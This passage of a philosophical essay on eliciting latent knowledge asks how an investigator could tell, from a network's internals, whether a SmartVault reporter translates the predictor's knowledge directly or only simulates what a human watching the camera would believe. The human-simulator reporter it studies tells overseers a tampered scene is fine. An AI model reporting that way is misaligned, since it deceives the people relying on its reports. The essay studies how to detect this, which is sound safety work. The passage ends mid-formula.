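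Another difficulty for reporters is that the honest translation may itself be complex. In the toy vault, the honest translation is simpler, since "the diamond is present" is shorter than "the diamond is present or the camera is tampered with". But if the predictor tracks only what occupies each point in space, as in ARC's example, an honest dictionary has to search for the diamond, while a dishonest one can read the screen from a single state. A complexity limit strict enough to exclude made-up mappings might exclude the honest one too, and larger predictors could make this worse.

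It would help to limit only the step from activations to the predictor's own variables, and to let the step from those variables to human terms be as long as it needs to be. The reason for the limit doesn't depend on a taste for simplicity. If the predictor relies on a variable, its later layers must be able to decode it. The code wouldn't always have to be linear, because several layers together can decode a good deal. The right limit therefore depends on what the network can do with its states, and an investigator can't set it just by looking at the mapping.

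### Requiring use

Most structural theorists already accept something like this. Williams describes broad agreement that a correspondence can give a system's states content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. Shea writes, "Isomorphisms are cheap, but most are not exploitable." This requirement rules out nearly all of Newman's relations, because nothing in a network responds to whether two patterns are related in a way that someone defined by pairing them with places in a town.

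An investigator can't show that a network uses a structure if her alignment map is unrestricted, though, because such a map can make interventions produce the predicted results even on a network that has learned nothing. She would have to choose which states and relations to test before seeing which choice makes the test succeed.

The scrambled dictionary for the vault is harder to exclude. The predictor does compute whether "the diamond is present or the camera is tampered with", because that condition determines what the screen will show. If use is all that matters, a state that tracks this condition qualifies as a representation. But the predictor uses the state to forecast the screen, and its success depends on the state matching the screen, whether or not the diamond is there. This counts against translating the state as "the diamond is present".

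## When a system uses a resemblance

The argument against the scrambled dictionary depended on what the predictor uses a state for. To apply that argument to a real network, an investigator has to say when a system uses a structural correspondence, and which one it uses when several fit. Shea proposed an answer in a 2014 paper and developed it in his 2018 book.

### Shea's definitions

Shea first defines success for a system in terms of its task functions. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly, from different inputs and in different conditions, and if something has stabilised it, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to keeping an organism alive. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. For example, a rat has the task function of getting back to a place where it once found food, because it can get there from many starting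 points and the food reinforced the habit.

Now take a relation R among vehicles that matches a relation Q among things in the world. In Shea's sense, the correspondence is exploitable if

1. the system's processing is systematically sensitive to R, and
2. Q and the things it relates are significant to the system, given its task functions.

"Systematically" means that R has the same kind of effect on later processing no matter which vehicles it relates. If R comes in degrees, the effect varies with the degree. R must also exist independently of how later processing treats the vehicles. Otherwise a look-up table with a separate reaction for each symbol would qualify, because one can always define a relation among symbols by comparing the reactions to them. Allowing such relations would bring back much of Newman's freedom.

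The first condition rules out relations among the colours of neurons, an example Williams takes from Shea's 2014 paper. Neurons may differ in colour, and their shades may happen to correspond to something in the animal's surroundings. But the shades represent nothing, because no process in the brain takes the difference in colour between two neurons as its input.

A more orderly code can fail for the same reason. Honeybee dances form a neat series, but a bee that watches one dance flies off without comparing it with another. Shea therefore denies that the dances are structural representations. Their content comes from their correlation with the nectar, which he counts as a separate source of content when a system uses it. Place cells meet the condition, at least on Shea's simplified picture of how rats plan. A resting rat runs through several sequences of cells that end at the food, then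 takes the route whose sequence finished soonest. Its choice depends on a relation among the cells, and is a good one because that relation matches distance.

An exploitable correspondence gives the vehicles content only if it also explains the system's success. Shea calls it an unmediated explanatory structural correspondence if it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions, through an algorithm that the vehicles and R implement. In such a correspondence, R holding between two vehicles represents that Q holds between the corresponding things. For example, one place cell firing soon after another represents that the two corresponding places are close together.

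The word "unmediated" excludes correspondences that help only because of another correspondence. Shea imagines a case in which the delays between place cells match differences in light intensity even better than they match distances. Distance would still be the better candidate for what the delays represent, because light intensity could help to explain how the rat finds food only if it varied with location.

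He also suggests a rough test: ask which correspondence would most improve performance if it were more accurate and most harm it if it were less accurate. In one experiment, people learned to turn one cartoon bird into another by adjusting the lengths of its legs and neck. The distances between their patterns of brain activity matched how similar the birds were in leg and neck length combined. A closer match with leg length alone would have helped them less, and a closer match with the overall size of the picture would hardly have helped at all. The test therefore favours the match with both lengths combined.

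Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, doubts that the distinction between mediated and unmediated explanations marks a difference in the world. The cell that makes a frog snap at prey responds to flies, which in the frog's normal surroundings are both small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. Shea chooses "nutritious flying object" as the content because it explains how the frog gets fed without the further fact that small dark things tend to be food. Egan replies that the frog exploits all of these correlations equally and that theorists prefer the most direct explanation for their own convenience. She makes the same objection to Shea's treatment of structural correspondences. Her point is most convincing when the candidate contents always occur together. When they don't, the difference between them is real, since a frog that caught only dark pellets would starve. A hidden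 theft separates the candidates in the same way, because the diamond is gone but the picture still shows it.

### Four conditions taken from maps

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski bases his account on the way people use maps. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, summarises it in four conditions that a vehicle must meet to be a structural representation of a target:

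1. The vehicle and the target are structurally similar.
2. A system exploits the similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
3. The vehicle can be decoupled from the target.
4. The system can detect the vehicle's errors.

A city map meets all four conditions. Its layout matches the city's, and travellers steer by it. Someone can plan a trip with it before having any contact with the city, and a traveller who keeps getting lost will conclude that the map is wrong. Decoupling can be weak, meaning that no causal chain runs from the target to both the vehicle and the part of the system that uses it, or strong, meaning that the whole system has no causal contact with the target.

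The first two conditions overlap with Shea's. He doesn't require decoupling or error detection, although the resting rat is his main example. In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) argue that meeting the four conditions is enough to make something a representation, but allow that there may be other kinds of representation.

The SmartVault's predictor plausibly meets the third condition, because it forecasts the results of plans that nobody has carried out. It meets the fourth less clearly, because training corrects the predictor only when its forecast differs from the recorded footage. If the predictor is wrong about the diamond but still forecasts the right footage, the error goes uncorrected.

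### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams draws on Shea's account to divide exploitation into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the relations among the vehicles. The second, success relevance, is whether performance depends on how well the internal structure matches the external one.

He describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, on language models that name capital cities, as possible evidence of causal sensitivity. When they asked for the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the activations. The model answered "Warsaw" with this vector and "Poland" without it. When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and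 often it only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers.

This shows that the answer depends on the added vector, which is not quite the same as depending on a relation between vehicles. Williams speculates that the model may compute the offset between its patterns for "France" and "Paris" and apply it to its pattern for "Poland". If so, its processing would be sensitive to such a relation.

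Even then, the relation might match something irrelevant. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well use the distances between its patterns of activity, but the asteroids don't help to explain how it catches flies. So an investigator can study causal sensitivity entirely inside a network, but to establish success relevance she also needs to know about the world and what counts as success. For a trained reporter, what counts as success may depend on its training.

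### A match that comes from another match

The earlier colour example comes from Abdou and colleagues' study of three language models trained on text. They compared the models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of perceived colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Williams raises the rival explanation that the models exploit the statistics of colour words, such as which words tend to appear near "turquoise", and that the match with the colours is a side effect.

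The definition of structural correspondence shows how this happens. Let f map activation patterns to words and g map words to colours. Suppose that both are structural correspondences, with R relating the patterns, U the words and Q the colours. Then

R(v₁, v₂) ↔ U(f(v₁), f(v₂)) ↔ Q(g(f(v₁)), g(f(v₂))).

The mapping from patterns to words and then to colours is therefore also a structural correspondence. So a network that models only how people use the words also matches the colours, to the extent that word use does.

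The vault example has a similar chain of matches. When people can see what is going on, their beliefs about the vault match the vault, so a structure in the reporter that matches their beliefs will match the vault as well. A researcher who compares the structure with the vault only in ordinary scenes will find a match even if the reporter is a human simulator. The structure will fail to match the vault where people's beliefs are wrong.

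Finding out which match a system uses requires cases where the candidates differ. For language models, Williams points out that the city most often mentioned with a country may not be its capital, as with Sydney in Australia or Lagos in Nigeria. He proposes altering a model's activations to see which match affects its performance more.

In the toy vault, such a comparison finds no difference, even when it includes the hidden theft. Suppose the predictor forecasts the screen with the rule 1 − C(1 − D), using one state for the diamond and one for the camera. If the first state matches the screen instead of the diamond, the forecast becomes 1 − C(1 − S). This equals S if the camera is sound. If the camera has been tampered with, it equals 1, which is what a tampered camera shows. The forecast is right in all four scenes whether the first state matches the diamond or the screen, so a better match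 with the diamond would not improve it.

Forecasts over time can help show whether a predictor tracks the diamond or only the screen. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a tampered camera and someone later repairs the camera. The screen first shows a diamond and then an empty room. A predictor that has tracked only the screen will predict that the diamond stays in the picture, while one that has tracked the theft will predict the change. The case that a predictor represents the diamond is therefore stronger if its training footage includes many situations in which the diamond's real location affects later pictures. This would not show that the reporter reads that representation.

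*Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Milkowski, 2025) argues that representational mechanisms can use several structural correspondences at once and detect inconsistencies between them. A predictor that models both the vault and the people watching it could use one structure for each.

### ARC's signs of knowledge

Christiano and colleagues treat it as a rough sign that a predictor "knows" a fact if some feature of its computation is robustly correlated with the fact and that correlation helps lower the predictor's loss.

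This has much in common with Shea's theory. The correlation resembles his other source of content, which applies to the honeybee's dances, and the link to a lower loss is a kind of success relevance. But ARC leaves out structure. Its rough sign doesn't require relations among the predictor's features to match relations among the facts, or later processing to respond to such relations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) likewise describes the aim as finding patterns in activations that robustly track the true state of the world.

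A lot therefore depends on "robustly". A feature that tracks the screen lowers the loss, and it fails to count as knowledge of the diamond only because its correlation with the diamond breaks down under tampering. A structural theory might give a further reason to exclude this feature, if a structural representation really differs from a state that simply turns on when the diamond is there.

### Are structural representations just detectors?

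A detector, or receptor, is a state that reliably occurs when some condition holds. Ramsey and others doubt that detectors are representations, because detectors seem to be only links in a causal chain. Facchin compares them to the firing pin of a gun. Its position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include it for that reason, but nobody thinks the gun represents anything. Ramsey's "job description challenge" is to say what a state must do inside a system to function as a representation. Structural representations are supposed to meet this challenge by working like maps.

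Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, describe structural similarity as a "fuel of success" and argue that it distinguishes structural representations from detectors. Facchin reports their argument about a thermostat whose strip takes a different shape at each of three temperatures. If someone shuffled the shapes, their order would no longer match the order of the temperatures, but the thermostat would still work as long as each shape occurred at its own temperature and led to the right response. On this view, O'Brien was wrong to attribute the thermostat's success to structural similarity.

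Critics reply that detectors have structure too. Morgan compares the oil light on a car's dashboard with its fuel gauge, and argues that the light is just as much a measuring instrument but has fewer states. Artiga thinks that the two sides mean different things by using a structure. He sets out five definitions, each stricter than the last, with a mechanism that meets each one:

| What the definition requires | Mechanism that meets it |
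|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system succeeds by using the vehicles | A cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound and off otherwise |
| The system also uses the relations among the vehicles | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Some component is sensitive to those relations (Shea's account) | Neurons that fire in step to show that two features belong to one object |
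| The system performs different mathematical operations on the vehicles | Finding food by comparing the present view with a remembered one |
| The system can use the vehicles when present input is not driving them | The rat's place cells |

The cricket's cell helps it escape from bats, which hunt with ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and an injection raises this to 100 times. As long as the cell still goes on and off at the right moments, the cricket escapes as often as before, so the cricket does not use the relation between the two rates. The bee does use a relation. If a child painted every flower in a garden pink, the bees there would learn to link pink with nectar, and the link would mislead them once the paint was gone.

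Facchin argues that some detectors meet even Gładziejewski's four conditions. He accepts that one can shuffle the shapes of the thermostat's strip, but says the thermostat will go wrong unless the order of the shapes in time matches the order of the temperatures. For decoupling, he cites a robot whose touch receptor can start a search for a target the robot has lost sight of. For error detection, he cites a network that registers the difference between its actual and predicted input.

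He also imagines a smoke alarm for a building where fires leave toxic fumes near the floor. A capacitor stores charge while a fire burns and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. Longer fires produce more charge and more fumes, so the charge indicates the level of fumes without being in contact with them. A timer and a heat sensor can then shut off the alarm if there was never a fire. According to Facchin, the capacitor now meets all four conditions even though it is just a battery.

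The argument about order in time is the least convincing part. If the strip has the wrong shape at some moment, the thermostat responds wrongly at that moment, whatever happened before. Nothing in the thermostat compares one shape with the next, so by Shea's standard its processing isn't sensitive to their order. The same is true of the capacitor, whose effect depends on its present charge. Facchin's examples are a bigger problem for the four conditions if "exploits" can mean something weaker than Shea's standard requires.

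Lee and Calder accept his examples for the sake of argument and suggest several replies. Philosophers might find a fifth condition, though no one has a good candidate. They might define the existing conditions more precisely. They might treat the difference between a detector and a map as one of degree, since the rat's map has a much richer structure than the thermostat. Or they might accept that a few elaborate detectors are representations, since an ordinary neuron that fires at a stimulus would still not qualify.

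Artiga has a different worry about the stricter definitions. He thinks that using a state to deal with something absent already looks like representation, and that this may explain why the rat's map is such a clear case, whether or not structure matters. He also doubts that the added conditions form a natural group, because a system can meet some without the others.

### A state with only two values

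If the predictor's state for the diamond has only two values, it looks a lot like the cricket's cell. It cannot be on and off at once, so in any one scene there is no relation between two vehicles for later processing to respond to. Its connections with the camera and screen states may not make it part of a structural representation either. The predictor computes the screen state from the diamond and camera states, but Shea denies that a step in a computation is a structural representation, because the step does not represent that a relation holds in the world. O'Brien and Opie's functional resemblance is a looser standard, which allows the matching relations to be causal. So structural theorists may disagree about whether the toy predictor has any structural representations.

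Logical consistency adds very little structure. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a language model's knowledge without labels, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features satisfy this consistency condition. For instance, a classifier could label "the diamond is present" true and "the diamond is gone" false whenever the lights are on, and do the reverse when they are off. Its labels would always be consistent, but they would depend only on the lights. In the paper's experiments, methods of this kind sometimes found another prominent feature instead of knowledge. The paper also predicts that future methods will have trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

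An investigator could still ask what the diamond's state correlates with and how that helps the predictor. On Shea's account, the answer would determine that state's content. But the third premise of the argument for an internal test would then rest on correlation and use. The test would be close to ARC's rough sign of knowledge and, like that sign, it would need scenes in which the diamond and its picture differ.

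A richer structure could reduce that need. Shea imagines adding to the rat's map a cell that has never responded to any place. The cell's links with the other cells would still make it represent a place, just as an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a place because of its position. The predictor in ARC's example, which has a node for every point in space, might work the same way. If it uses relations among the nodes to forecast how objects move, those relations could fix which point each node represents, even in scenes that no human can label. But they would not determine whether the object at that point is the diamond or a good fake.

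## Whether the test can do without the reporter's training history

Relations among a predictor's nodes can fix what each node represents only if the predictor's success depends on those relations, and the weights alone don't determine which outcomes count as success. Shea defines success by the past outcomes that stabilised the predictor's behaviour. So the states of two networks with identical weights could represent different things if the networks were trained differently. On his theory, an investigator who wants to check a reporter by examining its internals also needs to know how its developers trained it.

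### What the reporter's training rewards

Suppose the developers reward a reporter whenever its answer matches the human label. If every label is right, "it reports what is in the vault" and "it agrees with the human" describe its success equally well. But if the labeller sometimes marked the diamond "present" after a hidden theft, reporting the diamond's presence more accurately would lower the score. Shea's rough test is based on how a more accurate correspondence would affect performance, so in this case it favours the labeller's beliefs.

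Even with perfect labels, the two descriptions may not be equally good. Shea's frog has the task of catching food because food kept its habit of snapping going. A reporter's habits are kept going by agreement with the label, and the diamond affects the reward only through the label. But Shea allows functions from deliberate design to conflict with functions from other sources. His example is a glow worm that someone uses as a light-sensitive switch to turn on the heating after dark. The developers built the reporter to tell them about the vault, so it may have that function by design as well as a learned function of matching labels. This doesn't help distinguish a translator from a simulator, because the developers intended the same thing in both cases.

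Williams encounters the same problem with language models. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it for a while and nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the word people are most likely to write next, because most people still write "Warsaw".

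Williams decides which task a model has by looking at its training. Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing text, and the procedure corrects them only when they miss the actual word, regardless of whether their prediction makes the statement true. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward. Raters may mark an answer down because it is false, so Williams concludes that this stage can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

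His own example shows where that conclusion fails. Until raters hear the news about Kraków, they would mark "Warsaw" as right and "Kraków" as wrong. Raters reward the answer they believe, so they reward the truth only where they know it. A labeller who doesn't know about a hidden theft is in the same position as a rater who hasn't heard the news.

The standard of success also determines how to score an experiment. Williams discusses work by Chen and colleagues, who trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the values that fitted the city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing the activations toward those values helped only a little. Williams objects that neither model was trained on human ratings, so the right measure was how probable the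 answers were as text, not whether they were true. Someone who had the models but not their training history would not know which measure to use.

There is some reason to doubt that a test should depend on the reporter's training history. Two human simulators could have identical weights even though one was trained only on correct labels and the other partly on mistaken ones. On Shea's theory, the case that a simulator's states represent the labeller's beliefs is stronger for the second. But both will report that the diamond is present after a hidden theft, so anyone deciding whether to rely on them needs the same verdict on both.

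### Taking success from the predictor's task

An investigator could use the predictor's success instead of the reporter's. The predictor succeeds when its forecast matches the footage the camera later records. Labellers don't judge this, so their mistakes cannot affect it. The investigator would work out what the predictor's states represent from how they contribute to good forecasts, and then find out which of those states the reporter's answer depends on. The word "present" already has a meaning among the people who asked the question, so the investigator never has to decide what the reporter was rewarded for.

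The predictor's states can still represent more than pictures under such a standard. Williams points out that a model trained only on text might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting the likely word. If the text called for a speaker who was bad at geography, the model could start from the right capital and then adjust its answer. A predictor trained only on footage could likewise track the diamond as a step towards predicting the next picture.

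It also does not limit content to scenes that occurred in training. In Shea's example, someone learns from a few trees that the number of rings matches a tree's age. She can then date a tree with 42 rings, even if she has never seen that many, because the same process explains the old cases and the new one. Shea requires a common reason of this sort for any correlation that a system exploits. The predictor's state for the diamond could therefore still represent the diamond during a hidden theft, if whatever makes the state track the diamond in ordinary scenes still operates.

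This option still relies on training history, but it uses the predictor's, and the developers know what they trained the predictor to do. They would have to keep that history separate from the reporter's, because if training on human labels also adjusts the layers that the two share, the labellers' mistakes become part of the predictor's history too. Freezing those layers would avoid this. A more serious limit is that a fact with no effect on any footage cannot contribute to a good forecast, so the predictor's success gives no reason to say that a state represents that fact.

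Language models fit this option less well than the vault does, because they mostly learn to predict human writing, which includes people's mistakes. After the move to Kraków, a model should still predict "Warsaw" where people would mistakenly write it. The vault's camera can be tampered with, but its recordings aren't people's opinions about what happened.

### Functions without a past

One could also look for the reporter's function in what it does now. Shea considers how far this could go by imagining systems with no past. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble a small robot that runs along a line to a charging point and stops there. A random event then alters a register inside it, so that it reliably stops somewhere else. Shea thinks nothing settles whether the robot has failed at its old task or succeeded at a new one. If it had already recharged at the original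 point for a while, it would have failed, because those recharges would help explain why it was still running and, until the change, still disposed to go there.

Shea calls these "swamp" systems, after a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates a living creature. He accepts that a swamp system represents nothing when it first comes into existence, even if it exactly duplicates a system whose states have content. But on his account it soon acquires contents as it learns and keeps itself going. He finds this easier to accept than the view of standard teleosemantics, which ties content to evolved functions, that the creature would have no contents even after a long life of learning.

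This consequence is awkward for someone investigating an AI, because a perfect direct translator whose weights arose by chance would report a hidden theft correctly even though its states would have no content on Shea's theory. A more realistic problem is a downloaded model whose makers haven't disclosed how they trained it. It has a history, so its states may well have content on Shea's theory, but the investigator may be unable to find out what that content is.

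Shea also rejects the proposal that functions are effects that will help an organism reproduce in the future. Whether an effect will help depends on the organism's surroundings, and unless we use the past to decide which surroundings matter, too many effects count as functions. A reporter's future rewards likewise depend on whether its users check its answers or only judge whether they sound right.

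Cummins offers an alternative account that needs no history. Yates (2012) explains it in a review of Cummins's *The World in the Head*: a mechanism has the function of representing a target if its capacity to do so helps explain some capacity of the larger system. The investigator must still choose which capacity to explain. A human simulator can predict what people will believe about any scene, and it can also say where the diamond is in every scene that people understand. The target of its states is the labeller's beliefs if she is explaining the wider capacity, and arguably the diamond if she is explaining the narrower one.

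The investigator might prefer whichever explanation covers more of the reporter's answers. The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly argues that a person who assembles by chance in a swamp has meaningful thoughts because they are best understood as optimised to match the world, just as a chess grandmaster's moves are best explained by the desire to win. For a simulator, this favours the explanation that its answers are meant to match the labeller's beliefs, since only that explains its answer about a hidden theft. But the investigator must then know what the simulator would answer in that case, and the internal test was supposed to work without her having to catch it giving that answer. She would have to work the answer out from the mechanism.

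Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, questions whether content needs a standard of success. In his view, cognitive science explains how people's behaviour departs from what one would expect by default. For example, people who have seen "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. A psychologist can explain this with representations without calling it a success or a failure. Similarly, an investigator could ask which correspondences explain a reporter's pattern of answers without deciding which answers are good. This seems right for predicting a reporter's answers. But Rupert thinks much of Shea's framework may survive without a standard of success, including the idea that content explains how behaviour became stable. His objection therefore doesn't by itself remove the need for training history.

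### Content that nothing uses yet

The most radical option is to drop the requirement that a representation be used. In *Representation and Unexploited Content*, Cummins and colleagues (2006) argue that a representation can have content that its system cannot currently exploit. They think that any theory that can support cognitive science must allow for such content, and that teleosemantics cannot.

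An example from Cummins's earlier work, which Shea also discusses, is a driverless car that steers by a pin running along a slit in a card. As the car moves forward, the pin moves along the slit, and when the slit veers right, the wheels turn right. If the slit matches the track, the car gets round without hitting the sides. Someone could also add up the bends in the slit to work out whether the track ends facing the way it began, but the car has no part that could do this. On the view of Cummins and colleagues, the card could still carry that information as content. Shea would disagree, because the car doesn't use it.

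Unexploited content is close to what "latent knowledge" suggests. Before the developers add a reporter, no part of the system turns the predictor's state for the diamond into an answer. If that state already represents the diamond, a direct translator starts to exploit this content, while a human simulator leaves it unexploited. The fit is imperfect because the predictor in ARC's example does use the state to forecast footage. The 2006 proposal also covers facts that follow from the predictor's representation of the vault's layout but affect no forecast, such as which of two guards stood nearer to the diamond while both were out of the camera's view.

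But Newman's problem then returns. Yates notes that, for Cummins, representation is everywhere because isomorphism is everywhere, and that Cummins relies on targets to make this harmless. A structure that matches both the vault and people's beliefs about it would represent both. The investigator would need a target to determine which one matters, and targets depend on functions.

A weaker version would require the system to use only part of a structure, and the rest of the content would follow from that part. Shea's example of a new cell in the rat's map is close to this. If the predictor's forecasts rely on distances between nodes, those distances could also represent which guard was nearer, even though no forecast ever depended on that.

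### Flint's counterexamples

Safety researchers also have a reason to want a definition that does not depend on use. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the first post in a series, Flint (2021) looks for a physical test of whether knowledge is building up inside a system. Flint would want to know if a robot vacuum cleaner were acquiring a model of human psychology, whether or not it acted on the model. Flint also wants the test to examine the machine's internals, because its outputs might be deceptive.

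Resemblance fails as a definition because a map stored as zeros and ones looks nothing like a coastline. This is an objection to first-order resemblance, so a structural theorist can answer that the map's relations still match the coastline's. Mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another, fails because almost everything has it. Light reflected from the Earth alters the electrons in an orbiting rock, so the rock carries a lot of information about human affairs. Counting only information in digital states, like those of a computer, excludes the rock but ranks a constantly recording video camera above a person.

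*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in the series, tries to measure knowledge by its use. In its thought experiment, we freeze the world as a computer-driven go-kart enters a right turn and swap in a left turn. A kart that has modelled the right turn will handle the left turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, while a kart that just drives until it bumps into a wall will do no worse than usual. The drop in performance measures the kart's knowledge. This measure correctly gives no credit to a kart that saves all its sensor readings to a disk but still gets round by bumping into walls.

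But it also gives no credit to a crew that draws an accurate map of a coastline if their ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Flint finds it strange to deny that the map was knowledge. The example counts against any definition that requires actual use, but less clearly against Shea's. Sailors draw charts to steer by them, so this one could get its content from design even though nobody steered by it. The vacuum cleaner is a harder case for Shea, since nobody designed it to model psychology, and its training may not have rewarded it for doing so.

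A reader of the post replied that the argument for the map also works for the disk, because someone could retrieve the disk. They suggested that the two differ in how much computation it takes to get from the record to a decision. The vault example needs some limit of this kind, because the human simulator reads the same video and actions from which the predictor works out what happened to the diamond. If a state represented everything that someone could work out from it, the simulator would already be reading a representation of the theft.

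### How much of the test is internal

No option lets the investigator work from the network alone, but they differ in what else she needs.

| Source of the standard | What she needs besides the network and facts about the vault |
|---|---|
| The reporter's training | The labels, and which of them were wrong |
| The predictor's training | What the predictor learned to forecast, and from what data |
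| Present capacities | A choice of which capacity to explain, and the answers the reporter would give where beliefs and facts differ |
| Structure without use | A target, or another way to choose among everything the structure matches |

Considering structure apart from use seems the most internal option, but it leaves the most undecided. For a system like the SmartVault, the best choice is to rely on the predictor's training. Developers normally have the information this requires, and it makes the test independent of the reporter's labels, the part of the training history that either cannot separate the two reporters or favours the wrong one. The investigator could then examine which of the predictor's states the reporter's answers causally depend on and how the reporter combines them.

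## What makes a report direct, and how that differs from honesty

An investigator who traces a reporter's answers to particular internal states still has to show that those states model the vault rather than someone's beliefs about it. The structure of the states may not show which they model, because when people are right about the vault, an accurate model of their beliefs also matches the vault. Resemblance to the vault therefore can't be what makes a reporter a direct translator rather than a human simulator.

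The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* describes the general form of this problem, which Mauricio Suárez and Roman Frigg raise against theories that equate representation with isomorphism. Isomorphism is transitive (if A is isomorphic to B and B to C, then A is isomorphic to C), but representation isn't. A photograph of an old map of Paris represents the map, not the city, so an accurate photograph reproduces the map's mistakes, such as a misplaced bridge. Otávio Bueno and Steven French reply that representation must still require a partial match, because otherwise the successful use of models would be a miracle. Even if they are right, something besides the match has to determine whether the photograph represents the map or the city.

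### One layout with two uses

Cummins's distinction between content and target resolves much of the difficulty. Suppose a guard in the corridor watches the vault's screen and rings a bell if he thinks the diamond is gone, and a second camera films him. To predict the footage from both cameras, the predictor has to track the guard's opinion as well as the diamond. Suppose it stores two layouts in the same format, one for where things are and one for where the guard thinks they are. The layouts are identical in ordinary scenes, but after a theft hidden by a tampered camera, the pedestal is empty in the vault layout and still has the diamond on it in the guard layout.

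A layout that shows the diamond on its pedestal may be wrong about the vault but right about what the guard believes. Similarly, in Cummins's chess program, the same matrix can be right in one variable and wrong in another.

Activations have no variable names, and Cummins argues that a representation couldn't fix its own target anyway. Someone who reads "The Eiffel Tower is my target" represents that claim in order to understand the sentence, so the target is the sentence's meaning and not the tower. The investigator therefore has to look at how the predictor uses each layout. If she swaps the two layouts after a hidden theft, the predictor will forecast that the guard rings his bell while his screen shows a diamond, and that the diamond is still there when someone repairs the camera. Both forecasts are wrong, so the predictor's success depends on matching one layout to the vault and the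 other to the guard's opinion.

Shea's rule against mediated explanations gives the same result. The guard layout usually matches the vault, but that match helps to forecast the guard's behaviour only because his opinion usually matches the vault. The layout's match with his opinion explains the forecast without that further step, so the layout represents his opinion.

This works only if the footage includes people who are wrong. If nobody ever fools the guard, the same layout can represent either the vault or the guard's opinion of it, and the predictor's success won't show which. Another gap is that the reporter may build its own model of a human from the forecast footage. Since that model is not part of the predictor, the predictor's success doesn't show what that model represents. The investigator therefore has to examine both the predictor's states and how the reporter gets from them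 to its answer.

### Three conditions

ARC describes the direct translator without defining it exactly. The following definition is a reconstruction from ARC's description and Shea's theory. A report is direct on a question, over some range of scenes, when:

(a) the answer depends on the states that the predictor uses to track the fact in question;

(b) the correspondence that the predictor exploits in using those states is with that fact, and not with something that usually accompanies it;

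(c) if those states stay fixed while what a human would believe changes, the answer stays the same.

For a state with only two values, "correspondence" in (b) has to include correlation, because such a state may not be a structural representation on Shea's account.

In the toy vault, the direct translator's answer is D and the simulator's is 1 − C(1 − D). When C = 1, the simulator's answer is also D, so it too depends on the predictor's state for the diamond, by way of the screen. Condition (a) therefore excludes only reporters whose answers never depend on that state.

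Condition (c) separates the translator from the simulator. Let H be what a trusting human would believe, which in this example always equals S. With D fixed at 0, changing C from 1 to 0 changes H from "gone" to "present". The translator still answers "gone", but the simulator switches to "present". With D fixed at 1, H is "present" whatever the camera does, so those scenes cannot distinguish the two. The scrambled dictionary that translates "the diamond is present" as "the diamond is present or the camera is tampered with" also fails condition (c), because it has the same formula as the simulator.

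Without (b), a simulator could pass. Suppose the investigator picks out a state in the predictor that tracks the screen, but thinks it tracks the diamond. The simulator's answer depends on that state, so it meets (a). When she holds the state fixed, she also fixes what a trusting human would believe, so the answer can't change with the belief and the simulator appears to meet (c). Only (b) rules the simulator out, because it requires the state to track the diamond.

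### Hard cases

**Modelling how people use words.** A direct translator has to know what people mean by "diamond". A comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that many strings of text are correct answers, and that predicting which one a human would use takes a fairly good understanding of how people think. So a direct translator may contain much of what a simulator needs. Condition (c) allows this, because it concerns what a human would believe about the scene, not what she means by her words. The right answer about a vault holding a laboratory-grown stone would change if people stopped calling such stones diamonds, but not if a faulty camera misled them about what the vault holds.

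A reporter might also simulate a human who knows everything the predictor tracks, instead of one who sees the video. Its answer doesn't change when the screen fools the real human, so it is direct. That seems right, since ARC wants the translator to report what a human ought to believe. But the imagined human might keep some of the real one's false theories, and the reporter would fail (c) on any question where those theories affected the answer.

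**Reading the predictor's own model of a human.** A predictor that forecasts people's behaviour already has something like the guard layout. A second-hand simulator is a reporter that takes its answers from the predictor's model of a human instead of building its own. According to a summary posted under *A problem and three ideas*, the worry is that an AI that already has to predict humans might learn to say what they would say, because that is simpler than learning another translation from its knowledge into human language.

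This reporter is hard to catch because it does read variables in the predictor's world model, and those variables accurately represent what the guard thinks. Its answer would be direct if the question were what the guard thinks. As an answer about the diamond, it fails (c), because it changes with the guard's opinion while the variables for the diamond stay fixed.

That is still a mistake when the guard happens to be right. Cummins imagines a student asked to choose the best description of an experimental result. The result is that letters are easier to recognise in words, or in pronounceable strings that aren't words, than alone. The student chooses the statement that mentions only words. That statement is true, but Cummins calls choosing it an error because the target was a different truth, the one covering both kinds of string. A second-hand simulator can likewise produce a true sentence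 from a state that was never about the vault.

**Mixing both routes.** *A problem and three ideas* itself considers models that learn to predict both how a human will answer and what the real answer is, with almost all the computation in common. A reporter could combine the two. Suppose that it gives the probability that the diamond is present as

wD + (1 − w)H,

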